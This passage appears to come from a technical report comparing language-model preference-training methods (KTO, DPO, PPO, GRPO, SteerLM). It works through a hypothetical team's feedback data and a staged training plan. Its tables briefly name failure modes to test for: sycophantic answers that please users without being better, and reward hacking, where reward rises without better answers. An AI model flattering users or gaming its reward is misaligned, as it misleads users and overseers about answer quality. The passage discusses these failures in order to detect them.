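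The cleanest evidence comes from the experiments in earlier sections that changed one thing at a time. Switching from stored to fresh answers helped even when the loss stayed the same, while switching between well-tuned losses on stored data made little difference. The choice of loss for stored data therefore seems to add a few points at most, often less than better data or fresh answers would. The choice matters more in reinforcement learning. In Li's smallest model, calculating GRPO's loss for each token gave 32.5% on GSM8K, while calculating it for each whole answer gave 19.9%, barely better than the untrained model.

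### A team with three kinds of feedback

Suppose a team has 50,000 user ratings of its model's answers, 90% of them positive. It also has 5,000 pairs judged by experts, and 2,000 answers with attribute scores, two to a prompt. The team's options are:

| Objective | What it could use now | What the team would have to buy | Failure to expect first | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
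| KTO | All 50,000 ratings, plus 10,000 from splitting the pairs | Expert checks on a few hundred ratings | Answers that please users without being better | Sycophancy tests and blind expert comparisons |
| DPO | 5,000 pairs, plus about 700 from the scored answers | Nothing for a first run | A shift towards answers that nobody judged | Expert comparisons of new answers from early checkpoints |
| PPO or GRPO | The pairs for a reward model, and the users' prompts | Computation, then labels for the policy's new answers | A rising reward without better answers | An independent judge on held-out prompts |
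| SteerLM | 2,000 scored answers for the predictor, and 50,000 rated answers for it to label | Many more scores | Settings that barely change the answers | Prediction errors on held-out scores, and answers at several settings |

The ratings are the largest set but the least certain. There are 45,000 good ratings and 5,000 bad ones. If experts would reject 10% of the answers that users liked, 4,500 bad answers have good ratings, nearly as many as all the answers with bad ratings. Weighting the two groups in KTO can correct the imbalance but not these errors. The evidence that KTO tolerates imbalance also comes from the opposite case, where bad answers outnumbered good ones. Before training on the ratings, the team could have experts judge 200 liked and 200 disliked answers without seeing the ratings.

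DPO can use the expert pairs immediately, but the gain is likely to be modest. Ivison and colleagues tested four datasets with fewer than 10,000 pairs, and DPO on these changed the model's average score by between −0.6 and +1.2 points. The scored answers cover 1,000 prompts and would add only about 710 pairs if 29% were ties, as in HelpSteer2.

For PPO or GRPO, 5,000 pairs are more than the minimum of about 2,000 found with simulated labels, but the margin may be small with human labels. The users' prompts are useful here even if their ratings are not. But if the experts judged mostly medical questions and users mostly ask about travel, the reward model may be unreliable on the users' prompts.

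SteerLM would need the most additional data. HelpSteer2 trained its predictor on about ten times as many scored answers as the 2,000 available here. Matching that would take some 19,000 more answers, each with three sets of scores, before any filtering. This is hard to justify unless users need to set the attributes themselves. The 2,000 scored answers are more useful for checking whether a reward model favours verbose answers that are no more helpful.

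A reasonable plan would be to start with the expert pairs and add the rest in stages:

| Step | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|
| If the pairs contain another model's answers, fine-tune on the chosen ones first | Evidence, from DPO on SafeRLHF, though only for one small model |
| Run DPO on the expert pairs before trying PPO | Judgement. PPO can do better, but it takes more tuning and computation |
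| Fit a reward model and run one or two rounds of iterative DPO on users' prompts | Evidence that fresh answers usually help. Judgement that 5,000 pairs make a good enough reward model |
| Add the user ratings only if experts mostly agree with them | Judgement, supported by OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o |
| Leave SteerLM until users need adjustable answers | Judgement, based on the number of scores that earlier versions used |

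The team may still want to know whether KTO on the ratings would beat DPO on the pairs. Comparing only those two runs would change both the data and the loss, but a third run can separate their effects. The team can train KTO on the expert pairs, split into 5,000 good and 5,000 bad answers, and compare it with DPO on the same pairs to measure the effect of the loss. It can then train KTO on the 5,000 bad user ratings and a random 5,000 of the good ones. The difference between the two KTO runs comes from the source of the feedback, since the number and balance of ratings are the same.

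All three runs should start from the same model and get the same number of tuning attempts, with some prompts held out from every run. Experts can then compare the answers blind. With 400 comparisons, a difference of less than about five points would not be a good reason to prefer one method. In that case the team could choose whichever is cheaper to run and spend the savings on more expert labels.
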